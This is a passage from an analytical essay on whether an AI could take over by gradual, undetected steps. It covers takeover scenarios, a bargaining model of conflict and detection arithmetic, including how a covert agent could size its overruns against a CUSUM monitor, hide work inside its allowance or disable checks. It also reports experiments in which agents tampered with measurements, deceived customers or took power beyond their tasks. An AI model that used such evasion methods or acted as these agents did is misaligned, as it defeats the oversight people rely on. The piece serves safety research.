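Christiano disputes a different part of Barak and Edelman's argument. They expect developers to train most AIs on short tasks, and they see no reason why this should give an AI long-term goals. Christiano describes a way it could. Suppose a company trains an AI to write software and rewards it according to how the software performs in its first hour. This rewards good software, but it also rewards software that fakes the measurements or hides users' complaints. Months later, the company discovers some of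 these cases, marks them as bad behaviour and trains the AI again. The AI may learn not to tamper at all, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that the company would eventually notice. In the second case, it has to care about what happens months later.

Christiano's "wild guess" was that tampering of this kind had a 40 per cent chance of becoming a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same methods. A commenter objected that AIs would have to hide it almost perfectly, because otherwise some of the damage would reduce the company's profits and alarm its managers. Christiano agreed that the company would notice some damage. But he thought a little more training could often remove the visible problem, and that competition would push companies towards that solution if they had no easy way to fix the cause.

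As in *What failure looks like*, correcting visible failures favours AIs that look harmless. Here it also lengthens the AI's practice from an hour to several months, so the AI gets better at the patience that the incremental route requires. But this process works only while humans can still discover and correct failures, so the AI can learn how people respond to a discovery when they stay in charge, but not how they respond when they have to fight.

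### Four ways to have a decisive advantage

An AI that acts alone needs different skills from one that relies on others, and small steps give each a different kind of practice. Carlsmith distinguishes these cases in his four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

| Kind of advantage | What would have to be true | What small steps could teach |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI would succeed without help from other AIs | Most of the separate skills, but not how to beat everyone at once |
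| Coordination | A group of AIs would succeed together, and is able to coordinate | How to find allies and communicate, but not who stays loyal in a fight |
| Short-term correlation | Many AIs would disempower humans by seeking power within a short period, without coordinating | How each AI can gain power, but not when others will act |
| Long-term correlation | The same would happen over a long period | How to keep gaining power while humans correct some of the AIs |

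Carlsmith thinks humans could prevent a unilateral advantage by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI. But this may mean relying on other AIs. Defending against a superintelligent hacker, for example, might take a superintelligent defender, and the two could join forces. Humans could try to stop AIs from communicating privately, but that wouldn't prevent a correlated takeover, in which the AIs don't need to communicate and may even be rivals. A war, as in Christiano's scenario, or the sight of one AI rebelling could trigger such a takeover.

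In a correlated takeover, no AI has to be able to win alone, so it matters less that none has rehearsed a full takeover. But no AI can bring one about by practising, because the outcome depends on choices by other AIs that it can't control and may not know about.

Carlsmith concludes that a long-term correlation advantage is easier to prevent than a short-term one, because people have more time to notice and correct each instance. Suppose one AI escapes from its developer and starts copying itself in one country, and another does the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. If the escapes are a few days apart, humans have to deal with both together, but if they are six months apart, humans may have regained full control before the second. Carlsmith adds that a long-term advantage would be more worrying if it did exist, since even loosely related grabs for power would then be enough.

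The point about time also applies to a single AI that spreads its steps over several years. It gets more practice than an AI that acts in a week, and humans get more chances to find it and recover. But they can only correct what they notice, and an escape is much easier to notice than three extra hours of computing, which may reveal almost nothing.

### Whether there has to be a last step

So far the argument has assumed that the small steps end in a large one that the AI can't reverse. But Carlsmith mentions that any attempt at takeover has some probability of success, so there may be no single moment at which an AI acquires a decisive advantage. There may instead be a succession of AIs, each more likely to succeed than the one before. This blurs the line between the periods before and after an AI could win, but it doesn't make the attempt easier to reverse. An AI that openly tries to take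 over with a 60 per cent chance of success still can't return to its previous role if it fails.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay raised a more serious possibility, that humans could lose control without any AI or group of AIs gaining a decisive advantage. The reader thought the most likely near-term failure begins when more capable AI makes meaningful human control a disadvantage. People start a new process and then don't stop it when it goes badly, because they can't or won't. Any decisive advantage for the AIs would come later, as a result.

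If control passed this way, the AI would have no opposition to defeat, as in MIRI's scenario where people hand over power. Some human leaders have also gained power by removing checks on it one at a time. A takeover without open conflict is probably the best answer to the claim that practice won't carry over, because the last step would be no different from the earlier ones.

But it requires that humans never seriously try to take back control. A single determined attempt, perhaps by a new government or after a frightening accident, would force the AI into the contest it hasn't practised. Being useful makes an attempt less likely, but the AI can't rule one out and may have to avoid one for decades.

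### Why humans might act early

Humans also have a reason to start the contest before the AI is ready. Goldstein explains it with the political scientist James Fearon's bargaining model of war. Two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If one side has a chance *p* of winning, and war destroys a proportion *d* of the pot, then war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to that side and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to the other. With even odds and a war that destroys a fifth of the pot, each side can expect 0.4 from fighting. Both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than 0.4. They fight only if something prevents a deal, such as a shift in power.

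A two-round example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that humans have an 80 per cent chance of beating the AIs today but would have only a 30 per cent chance in the second round, that war again destroys a fifth of the pot, and that the winner of a war today keeps what is left in both rounds. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a round to the humans, or 1.28 in total. If they wait, fighting in the second round would be worth only 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the AIs need not offer them more than that. Even if the AIs gave up the entire pot in the first round, the humans would end with only 1 + 0.24 = 1.24, so they do better by attacking now. The AIs could promise to offer more in the second round, but nothing would force them to keep that promise.

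The result changes if the humans' chance falls only from 80 to 70 per cent. They are then sure of at least 0.56 in the second round, so any share above 0.72 in the first makes peace better than war for them. The AIs would also do better by offering this than by fighting, because a war today would be worth only 0.16 a round to them. Goldstein cites Fearon's similar argument that rational sides may be able to avoid war reliably when power shifts continuously. Small steps therefore have an important advantage for an AI, because each one may be too small to be worth fighting over. After a long series of them, humans could be very weak without ever having had a good time to fight.

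But humans can accept a small shift only if they know how large it is. An AI that gains power secretly makes no offers, and when people discover it, they may learn in one week of small gains made over two years. To them, this is a large and sudden shift, and they have also just learned that the AI deceived them. Goldstein considers sudden shifts the dangerous kind, partly because they leave the weakening side little time to find allies or build its own strength. He gives the example of Israel, which attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

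People may still fail to act in time. Goldstein expects many to be overconfident because they find it hard to imagine AIs as anything but obedient servants. Someone who is certain of winning later has no reason to fight now. People may also tolerate an AI's growing power if they profit from trading with it. Goldstein's model applies only to AIs with roughly human levels of power, since a vastly stronger AI would not need to bargain.

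These reasons for delay are weakest at the beginning, when acting has few downsides. A company that finds a year of unexplained overruns can shut the agent down the same day, and the agent has had no practice at preventing a shutdown.

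## A simple model of learning against exposure

If a company can shut its agent down the day it finds the overruns, the agent depends on nobody finding them. Some arithmetic shows how quickly the chance of staying undetected shrinks as the steps add up, and how fast the agent would have to learn to stop the decline. The numbers are invented for illustration except where a source is named.

### A constant risk

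Let *q* be the chance that someone notices a given step and acts on it. If *q* is the same every time and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through *n* steps is

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

If the chance of discovery at each step, *q*, is 1 per cent, the agent has a 90 per cent chance of getting through 10 steps undetected but only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100. A hundred steps that each look safe therefore carry a combined 63 per cent chance of discovery.

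Dividing a large gain into small steps therefore makes it safer for the agent only if halving a step more than halves its risk. This can happen, for example, if the company only reviews overruns above five hours. If the risk shrinks in proportion to the step, the total risk is roughly the same as with fewer, larger steps.

### How fast the agent has to learn

Now suppose the agent gets better at avoiding notice, so that step *k* carries a risk of *q*₁/*k*^*a*, where *q*₁ is the risk of the first step and *a* measures how fast the agent learns. If *a* is 0, the agent learns nothing. If *a* is 1, the tenth step is a tenth as risky as the first, and if *a* is ½, the risk doesn't fall to a tenth until the hundredth step. The table uses a first-step risk of 5 per cent.

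| Learning rate *a* | Risk of the 100th step | Chance of getting through 100 steps | Chance of getting through 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| ½ | 0.5% | 39% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 77% | 61% |
| 2 | 0.0005% | 92% | 92% |

The bottom row differs in kind from the others, because the chance stays near 92 per cent however many steps follow. To see why, take the logarithm of the chance of getting through *n* steps. When the risks are small, this is approximately

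−*q*₁ × (1 + 1/2^*a* + 1/3^*a* + … + 1/*n*^*a*).

If *a* is 1, the sum in brackets grows without limit, because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than a half, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. If *a* is below 1, the terms are larger and the sum grows faster. The sum is finite only if *a* is above 1 (about 1.64 when *a* is 2). So the agent can keep taking steps indefinitely with a bounded total risk only if every doubling of its experience more than halves the risk of a step.

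That is a demanding condition, but an agent with a finite plan may not need to meet it. At *a* = 1 and a first-step risk of 5 per cent, the agent's chance of going unnoticed halves each time the number of steps grows by a factor of about a million. With a first-step risk of 50 per cent, it halves each time the number of steps grows by a factor of about four. An agent that starts out hard to notice can therefore take many steps without learning especially fast.

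### When the defenders learn too

If improvements in monitoring multiply the risk of step *k* by *k*^*d*, the agent's effective learning rate falls to *a* − *d*. An agent that learns at rate 1 against defenders who learn at rate ½ has a 39 per cent chance of getting through 100 steps, compared with 77 per cent if the defenders did not learn. If the two sides learn equally fast, the chance falls back to 0.6 per cent.

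Researchers have found learning curves of this shape in conflicts between adapting opponents. *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (2011) reports that in each province of Afghanistan and Iraq, the time between days with fatal attacks on coalition troops roughly followed τₙ = τ₁*n*^(−*b*), where τ₁ is the first interval, τₙ is the *n*th and *b* measures how quickly the attacks speed up. In the simplest version of the theory, which resembles a series of coin tosses, *b* is ½. According to *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014), *b* = 0 means the two sides are evenly matched, and drone strikes against insurgents follow a different pattern in which the state has almost complete control.

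These curves measure how often attacks succeed, not how often attackers are caught, so they don't give a value for *a*. But they show that a weaker side can keep improving against a stronger one that is also adapting.

Defenders may also improve in jumps. Suppose the company replaces its monitoring after every 10 steps, and the agent's knowledge of the old system is useless against the new one. The agent's risk then returns to 5 per cent with each replacement. Even an agent that learns at rate 2 has only a 45 per cent chance of getting through 100 steps, and practically none of getting through 1,000, because it must repeat the risky early steps against each new system.

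This favours defenders who change their checks on a schedule over those who wait to learn from incidents, since the latter learn nothing while the agent goes unnoticed.

### When one discovery reveals the earlier steps

In the model so far, a step that nobody notices at the time is never discovered. In practice, its record remains and can be found later. Suppose the agent takes one step a week, and each record has a 0.1 per cent chance of being noticed every week. If records were visible only in the week they were made, the agent would have a 95 per cent chance of going unnoticed for a year. If they stay visible, 52 records have built up by the end of the year, and the chance falls to 25 per cent. If the company deletes each record after 13 weeks, the chance is 55 per cent.

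Stopping doesn't help the agent much. If it stops after a year, its 52 records still carry a combined exposure risk of about 5 per cent a week for as long as the company keeps them.

A discovery may also cost the agent everything it has gained. *burglar problem* (2016) is a worked exercise about a thief who adds to his loot each day unless he is caught. He should stop once the loot passes a certain threshold. If each step brings a gain *g*, and discovery means losing a total of *x*, another step is worthwhile only if

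(1 − *q*)(*x* + *g*) > *x*.

With a constant risk of 5 per cent, the burglar should stop after collecting 19 days' worth of loot. This calculation compares stopping now only with stopping one step later. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter on optimal stopping, explains that this comparison is enough when stopping, once it becomes the better choice, remains so. Problems with no final date must also meet some extra conditions.

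Learning changes how long the burglar should continue. At a learning rate of ½, he should continue for about 400 days, because his risk keeps falling while his loot grows. At a rate of 1 or more, he should never stop, because his risk falls at least as fast as his loot grows.

But a burglar can retire on what he has stolen, while an AI that wants control of the world gains little from getting a twentieth of the way there. It may be rational for the AI to continue long after a burglar would have stopped, which gives people more chances to catch it.

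### Monitoring that adds up weak evidence

Even if no single overrun is suspicious, a hundred of them may be. Statisticians study this problem as quickest change detection, and *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) reviews the main methods. Early quality-control charts compared each measurement with fixed limits and ignored earlier ones. The statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence across measurements, a method now called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, test.

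For each job, the monitor calculates how likely the observed computing time would be if the agent were taking extra, divided by how likely it would be if nothing had changed. It adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running score. If the score falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero, so a long innocent period can't offset later evidence that the agent is taking extra. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold *h*.

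Suppose computing times normally vary around their average in a bell curve, and the agent raises the average by δ standard deviations. If a job lies *x* standard deviations above the old average, it adds δ*x* − δ²/2 to the score. On normal jobs this averages −δ²/2, and once the agent starts taking extra it averages +δ²/2. The score therefore takes roughly

2*h*/δ²

jobs to reach the threshold. Setting *h* to the natural logarithm of the desired number of jobs between false alarms is enough to keep false alarms that rare.

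Suppose a company's jobs vary with a standard deviation of six hours, and it accepts one false alarm per 1,000 jobs. The agent's three extra hours per job are half a standard deviation, and *h* is about 6.9, so the alarm comes after about 55 jobs, when the agent has taken 166 hours. If the agent takes an hour and a half per job instead, the alarm comes after about 221 jobs, and the total is 332 hours. Halving the step size quadruples the delay but only doubles the total gained.

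An alarm that checked each job separately, with the same rate of false alarms, would take about 210 jobs to catch the three-hour overruns. Veeravalli and Banerjee show how adding up evidence across observations can reveal a small change. They plot random numbers whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation halfway through. The change can't be seen in the plot, but a test related to CUSUM detects it after about 500 more observations.

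These calculations assume the company knows what size of overrun to look for. If it tunes the test for three extra hours and the agent takes less than one and a half, the score drifts downwards on average despite the overrun. A company that didn't know the size would need to run several tests tuned for different sizes, or one that estimates the size as it goes.

### Why ever smaller steps stop paying

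An agent can't take an unlimited amount just by going slowly enough. Halving the steps doesn't always double the total, because sooner or later the alarm will go off by chance. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) analyzes the case where the adversary knows how often the monitor raises false alarms and chooses its step size accordingly.

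They treat the observations as a continuous stream, for which exact formulas exist. If the alarm goes off by chance every γ jobs on average, these are

γ = (2/δ²)(*e*^*h* − *h* − 1) and delay = (2/δ²)(*e*^(−*h*) + *h* − 1).

The table applies them to the same company, with a false alarm every 1,000 jobs. The delays are shorter than the rule of thumb suggests because the rule's threshold is higher than necessary.

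| Extra hours per job | Average number of jobs before the alarm | Total extra hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31 | 93 |
| 1.5 | 83 | 125 |
| 0.75 | 193 | 145 |
| 0.19 | 563 | 107 |

The total peaks at about 146 hours, when the agent takes just under 40 minutes per job. If it takes less per job, it has more time before an alarm, but not enough to make up for the smaller amounts. An agent taking a few seconds per job wouldn't shorten the wait for an alarm at all, but it would gain almost nothing.

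Ramtin and colleagues prove that the largest total grows with the square root of γ, and that the adversary reaches it by taking steps proportional to 1/√γ. In *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026), they find the same transition for separate observations, such as individual jobs. There, the adversary stays covert (meaning the delay grows in proportion to γ) only if its effect on the data shrinks fast enough as false alarms become rarer.

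This matters to a company deciding how many false alarms to tolerate. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey, describes how a higher threshold brings fewer false alarms but slower detection. If an agent always takes three hours, going from a false alarm every 1,000 jobs to one every million roughly doubles the delay, by the rule of thumb. But an agent that adjusts its steps to the new threshold could take about 32 times as much.

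To do this, the agent has to know the setting. Otherwise it must guess or experiment, and the monitor is built to catch experiments like an overrun that is too large by the agent's own calculations.

### The square-root law

A similar limit applies to covert communication, in which a sender tries to transmit information without a watcher detecting the transmission. Bash, Goeckel and colleagues (2015), in *Hiding Information in Noise*, explain it in terms of radio noise. Over *n* observations, the total power of the noise is proportional to *n*, but its random variation is proportional only to √*n*. The watcher will notice if the sender adds much more power than this variation, so the sender can hide only about √*n* bits of information in *n* observations, a result known as the square-root law. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) contains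 the original proof, and researchers have since extended the law to many other channels, including quantum ones.

For the agent with the computing quota, random variation in the total is about 60 hours over 100 jobs and 600 hours over 10,000. With a hundred times as many jobs, the agent can hide only about ten times as much, so the amount it can hide per job falls from 36 minutes to less than four. As the number of jobs grows further, that amount approaches zero, though the agent can keep taking some.

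The law has exceptions, some of which would help an AI a great deal. Bash and colleagues explain that the sender can do better if the watcher doesn't know how much noise to expect or when the transmission might happen. A company that has just started using agents may not know how much computing they normally need. If an agent has overrun on every job since its first day, the overruns are part of the baseline and there is no change to detect.

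Another exception comes from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking objects such as images. A sender who replaces part of the image, using a good enough statistical model of images, can escape the square-root limit. The agent could do something similar by finishing a 100-hour job in 97 hours and keeping the other three for itself. The recorded total would still be 100 hours, so no test based on totals would detect this, however long it ran. The company would have to check what the agent did with the time.

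So the square-root law limits an agent that adds its own activity to a well-understood baseline, but not one that works inside its allowance, where a useful and trusted AI can hide most easily.

### What a quiet step can teach

A drawback of small steps for the AI is that the safer they are, the fewer reactions it sees. Its total exposure is the sum of the risks of all its steps. If it could carry on after each discovery, this sum would also be the average number of reactions it would see. With a constant risk of 5 per cent, that is five reactions in 100 steps. At a learning rate of 2, it is 0.08 over an unlimited number of steps, so the AI will most likely never see a reaction.

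This makes the most favourable row of the learning table hard to believe. An agent whose risk falls that quickly needs a lot of feedback, but it gets almost none from the people it is trying to avoid. It would have to learn in other ways, such as by reading the company's security policies or watching what happens to other agents.

The lack of a reaction is also weak evidence of safety. After 100 steps without one, an agent still can't confidently rule out a risk of 3 per cent per step, since at that risk it would get this far about 5 per cent of the time. If the risk is 3 per cent, its chance of getting through the next 100 steps without a reaction is also about 5 per cent.

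Mild reactions are the main exception. A scheduling system might reject one request in five without notifying anyone, so an agent could collect dozens of rejections at little risk, but it would learn only about the scheduling system.

### What the option to abandon a plan is worth

A small step can still be worth taking if it shows the AI that a larger plan won't work. Suppose a plan has a 30 per cent chance of being sound, in which case it is worth 100 to the AI, and a 70 per cent chance of being flawed, in which case it costs 60. An AI that has to commit itself at the start can expect

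0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60 = −12,

so it shouldn't try. If a small trial would reveal any flaw, and abandoning the plan then costs 5, it can expect

0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 5 = 26.5.

The option to abandon the plan is worth 38.5, which turns a bad gamble into a good one. This is the strongest support in the arithmetic for the incremental reply, because the AI gains that value just by avoiding the worst outcomes, without becoming any more skilled.

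The benefit depends on the AI losing little if it withdraws and on the trial revealing enough of the flawed plans. If the trial leaves records that raise the loss from withdrawing above about 43, the plan is no longer worth starting. If the trial reveals fewer than about 31 per cent of flawed plans, the AI would do better not to begin, even though it loses little by withdrawing. A trial too small to provoke anyone may well reveal fewer than that if the flaw lies in how people would respond.

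### When many AIs are preparing

An AI that practises carefully may still lose its chance because another AI was careless. *The first AGI will be a buggy mess* simulates this with 1,000 scheming AIs, each secretly gathering resources until it thinks it is ready to attack. The right preparation time is 10 years, and the AIs' estimates of it are correct on average, with a standard deviation of 2 years.

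The first attack most often comes after about 3.8 years, because the most overconfident AI moves first. The sceptic calls this the "Leeroy Jenkins principle", after a video game player who charges into battle while his team is still planning, and expects the resulting warning shot to spoil the other AIs' plans. With 10 AIs, the first attack typically comes at about 7.5 years, and it is still too early in all but about one in a thousand cases. With three, it has a reasonable chance of coming on time, one in eight, since each AI is equally likely to guess too high or too low.

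In another version, developers release the AIs over five years. As the AIs improve, the preparation time falls from 10 years to 1 and their estimates get more accurate. In 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature. The AIs did better when the sceptic spread the releases over 50 years and started from a preparation time of 100 years. Even an overconfident early AI would then wait so long that a better one could overtake it. Cutting the starting preparation time to 70 years made the first attack premature again.

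None of the AIs in these simulations learns while it prepares, so feedback from small steps could change the result. The earliest of 1,000 guesses is typically a little more than three standard deviations below the average. If practice reduced the standard deviation from 2 years to 6 months, the first attack would come at around 8.4 years, which is still early, but much less so. If each AI's estimate improves like an average of independent observations, reducing the standard deviation that much would take 16 times as many observations.

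Feedback could also make things worse for the AIs. If small thefts of computing time keep succeeding, all the AIs may conclude that humans are easier to beat than they really are. The average guess would then fall below 10 years, and more practice of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

It also matters whether the AIs make their mistakes independently. A thousand copies of one model that share their notes may all reach nearly the same estimate. They would then behave more like one AI than a thousand, because the most overconfident copy would be only slightly more confident than the rest. They could also talk an impatient copy out of attacking.

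Small steps also carry a greater risk of exposure when many AIs take them. Suppose each AI learns fast enough to have a 92 per cent chance of never being noticed. The chance that nobody notices any of them is 78 per cent for three AIs, 43 per cent for 10 and practically zero for 1,000. An AI on the incremental route therefore needs its rivals to be careful too, or people to treat each discovery as an isolated fault.

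### What the models leave out

The research group EleutherAI discusses the value of such models in *dynamical models of ai governability*. So many of the quantities are uncertain that a model like theirs shouldn't be used to say which future is likely, but it can show which uncertainties would reverse its prediction. The same applies here, since nobody has measured *q*₁ or *a* for an AI seeking power, and a modest change in either can turn a hopeless plan into a promising one.

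The models also treat noticing a step and acting on it as the same thing, but an engineer may see every overrun and dismiss them all as bugs, in which case better statistics won't help. The steps may not be independent either, since a single audit can uncover fifty of them and one lenient manager can let fifty through.

The models also do not let the agent interfere with the monitoring. Suppose it could permanently disable the company's checks at a 20 per cent risk of discovery. If each step otherwise carried a 1 per cent risk, disabling the checks would be safer for an agent that planned more than 22 further steps. The agents in Cotra's scenario take the same kind of risk early on.

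Perhaps the model's most important omission is growth in the size of the steps. A thousand overruns of three hours come to 3,000 hours, or about four months on one machine, which is far too little to threaten anybody. To become a threat, the agent has to take larger steps over time. If the size of each step grows in proportion to the number of steps taken, and the risk of each step grows in proportion to its size, the agent's learning rate has to exceed 2 instead of 1 for the total risk to stay bounded. Each doubling of its experience would then have to make it more than four times as good at hiding a step of any given size.

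## Experiments on learning by doing and on taking extra access

Researchers have measured how well AI agents learn an unfamiliar environment by acting in it and, separately, how often agents take access or resources that a task doesn't call for. An AI gaining power gradually would have to keep doing both for a long time. Nobody has measured how quickly an AI gets better at taking computing time unnoticed.

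### Learning a game without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes tests of general intelligence, released small puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to work this out by trying things and watching what changes. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so general knowledge doesn't help much.

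The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. If a good human player finishes a level in 10 actions and an AI takes 100, the AI gets (10/100)², or 1 per cent, for that level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking for longer doesn't lower the AI's score.

This makes the score more relevant to the incremental route than a simple pass rate. Every action a rule-breaking AI takes is another chance for someone to notice, so an AI that can work out a company's checks from five small probes is much less likely to be caught than one that needs fifty.

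The foundation says that humans can solve all of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best AI score was 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that these two newer models did no better. Later in 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That was the record on the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves.

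ARC Prize also reported a score of 99.9 per cent for Astra on a different harness. On the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long sessions, so the 99.9 per cent isn't comparable with the earlier scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely repeated comparison between that figure and the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored on the standard harness. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

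### What remembering adds

The model and the games were the same on both harnesses, so the gap between the scores is itself useful evidence. Astra scored 96.7 per cent using OpenAI's features, even with its reasoning setting at "none". That was far more than it scored on the standard harness with the setting at maximum.

OpenAI had already seen something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the list got too long, the harness dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their scores, but ARC Prize's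 own tests of Astra support this result.

So some of the agents' apparent inability to learn was really forgetting. This matters for the incremental route because forgetting is a weak safeguard. A company that gives an agent a week-long job will want it to remember what it learned earlier in the week, and can't easily make it forget only how the scheduler reacts to overruns.

Astra also learned from fewer actions than people did. With OpenAI's features, it used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level on 96 per cent of levels, and about 52 per cent fewer on average. Once a leading model understood a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AIs to need far more exploration than people even in games they could solve. In a separate set-up that let it run code, Astra wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with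 moving guards, it wrote one program to model their patrols and another to check its predictions against what happened.

A saving of that size could greatly reduce an AI's risk of detection. In the simple model, an AI with a 1 per cent risk of detection per step had a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 steps undetected. If it could learn as much from 48 steps, its chance would be 62 per cent, without it being any better at hiding.

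But a company is less predictable than the games in ARC-AGI-3, where the rules are fixed, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and nothing happens until the player moves. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which introduces a dataset of people thinking aloud as they play these games, describes how unexpected results can lead a learner to run an experiment, revise a rule or change the plan. That works well when an unexpected result means the learner has the rule wrong, but in an office it might just mean that a different manager was on duty.

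The scores also measure learning within one game, not between games. The foundation deliberately makes the games different, and an early experiment showed that a ready-made strategy can transfer poorly. Researchers had designed harnesses after seeing three of the public games. With one harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a version of one game and zero on another game. Without it, the model scored zero on both. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that success on games the harness designers had seen didn't carry over to games they hadn't.

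### Running a shop

A business gives slower and messier feedback than a game. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, created a simulated vending-machine business called Vending-Bench. Its founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, described it in a 2025 paper. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It must find suppliers, order stock, set prices and keep the machine full. Each run can last several simulated months.

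The best of the early models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average net worth of about $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But its results varied widely, and its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. Every model had runs that went badly wrong, in which agents misread delivery dates, forgot what they had ordered, or got stuck in bizarre loops from which they rarely recovered. In one run, Claude wrongly thought its stock had arrived, decided to close the business, and then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

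Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and when the agent's memory filled up. So even an agent that still has the relevant facts in memory may not use them to correct a mistake. This weakness differs from the forgetting in ARC-AGI-3 and is more serious for an AI that has to stick to a plan for months.

Later models did much better. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average in a revised version that runs for a simulated year. Some of its methods were dishonest, such as promising a customer a refund and then keeping the money. But Andon Labs had told the agent to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so this is better evidence of what a model will do when given a broad instruction than of a wish to accumulate money for itself.

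Anthropic and Andon Labs also tried the idea with a small, real shop, in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The value of the business fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and let staff talk it into discounts.

One of those discounts is a good test of learning. An employee asked whether it made sense to offer Anthropic's staff a special price when nearly all the customers worked for Anthropic. The agent agreed and announced a plan to end the discounts. Although the feedback was unusually clear and the agent had drawn the right conclusion from it, it was offering the discounts again within days.

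The shop did better in a second phase later that year, when loss-making weeks became much less common. But by then Anthropic had brought in newer models, given the agent better tools for keeping records, and made it check prices and delivery times before it promised anything. People had learned from the agent's mistakes and changed the system. A rogue agent trying to get better at something its developers don't want couldn't count on such help.

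Project Vend also had something close to opponents, since customers enjoyed trying to exploit the shop. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried a version in its newsroom, reporters persuaded the agent to give away its stock, though they did it for fun and weren't trying to stop an AI from gaining power. An agent with this weakness would have to improve before it could keep control of stolen computers against a security team. That was true of the models of 2025, however, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores show how quickly this kind of weakness can shrink.

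### Carrying lessons to the next task

The incremental route depends most on lessons that last from one task to the next, and researchers have tested simple ways to preserve them. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) let a model keep a running file of useful methods while it worked through a series of problems. In one series, GPT-4o had to combine four numbers to make 24. It solved about 10 per cent of the puzzles without the file and 99 per cent with it, because it found that a short program could search all the combinations, and then reused the program.

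Ouyang and colleagues tested more varied work in *ReasoningBank* (2025), in which agents carried out tasks on websites. After each task, the model judged for itself whether it had succeeded and wrote down a short lesson from the success or failure. It looked up the relevant lessons before later tasks. On a standard set of web tasks, this raised the success rate by roughly 5 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model.

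We should expect about this much difference between the gains, because one trick solves all the number puzzles, while websites differ enough that a lesson from one helps only a little with another. A computing scheduler is probably more like the number puzzles, since a request that passes on Monday will usually pass on Friday. The people who read its logs are more like the websites, in that learning what one of them lets through helps only a little in predicting another.

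In both studies, the agents could also write down their lessons openly, which an agent with something to hide can't safely do.

### Taking more access than a job needs

An agent could be very good at learning and still never take anything it wasn't given. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested whether models take more than they are given when they work as a system administrator, the person who looks after an organisation's computers. They defined power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what a task requires. In one task, the agent has to create an account that lets an auditor read certain log files. The agent is seeking power if it also gives itself permanent control of the machine.

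Each agent worked through ten tasks in a single conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. It could see the names of the remaining tasks and got test results as it worked. The researchers threatened some agents with termination if they passed fewer than 70 per cent of the tests, and warned some that reviewers would look for shortcuts. Each of the seven models did ten runs under each of the four combinations of threat and warning, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

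An AI judge flagged power-seeking in 51 of them. Human reviewers rejected 11 of these cases, leaving 40, or 1.4 per cent. The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 1.03 per cent and GPT-5.2 at 1.54 per cent.

Even the highest of these rates probably overstates the tendency. Gemini 2.5 Pro often finished a task and then started the next one on the list, guessing what it involved from its name. Doing this without permission exceeds an agent's authority, but it doesn't gain the agent anything it could use later. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this behavior to confusion, and they say they would have found a lower rate if they had separated such cases.

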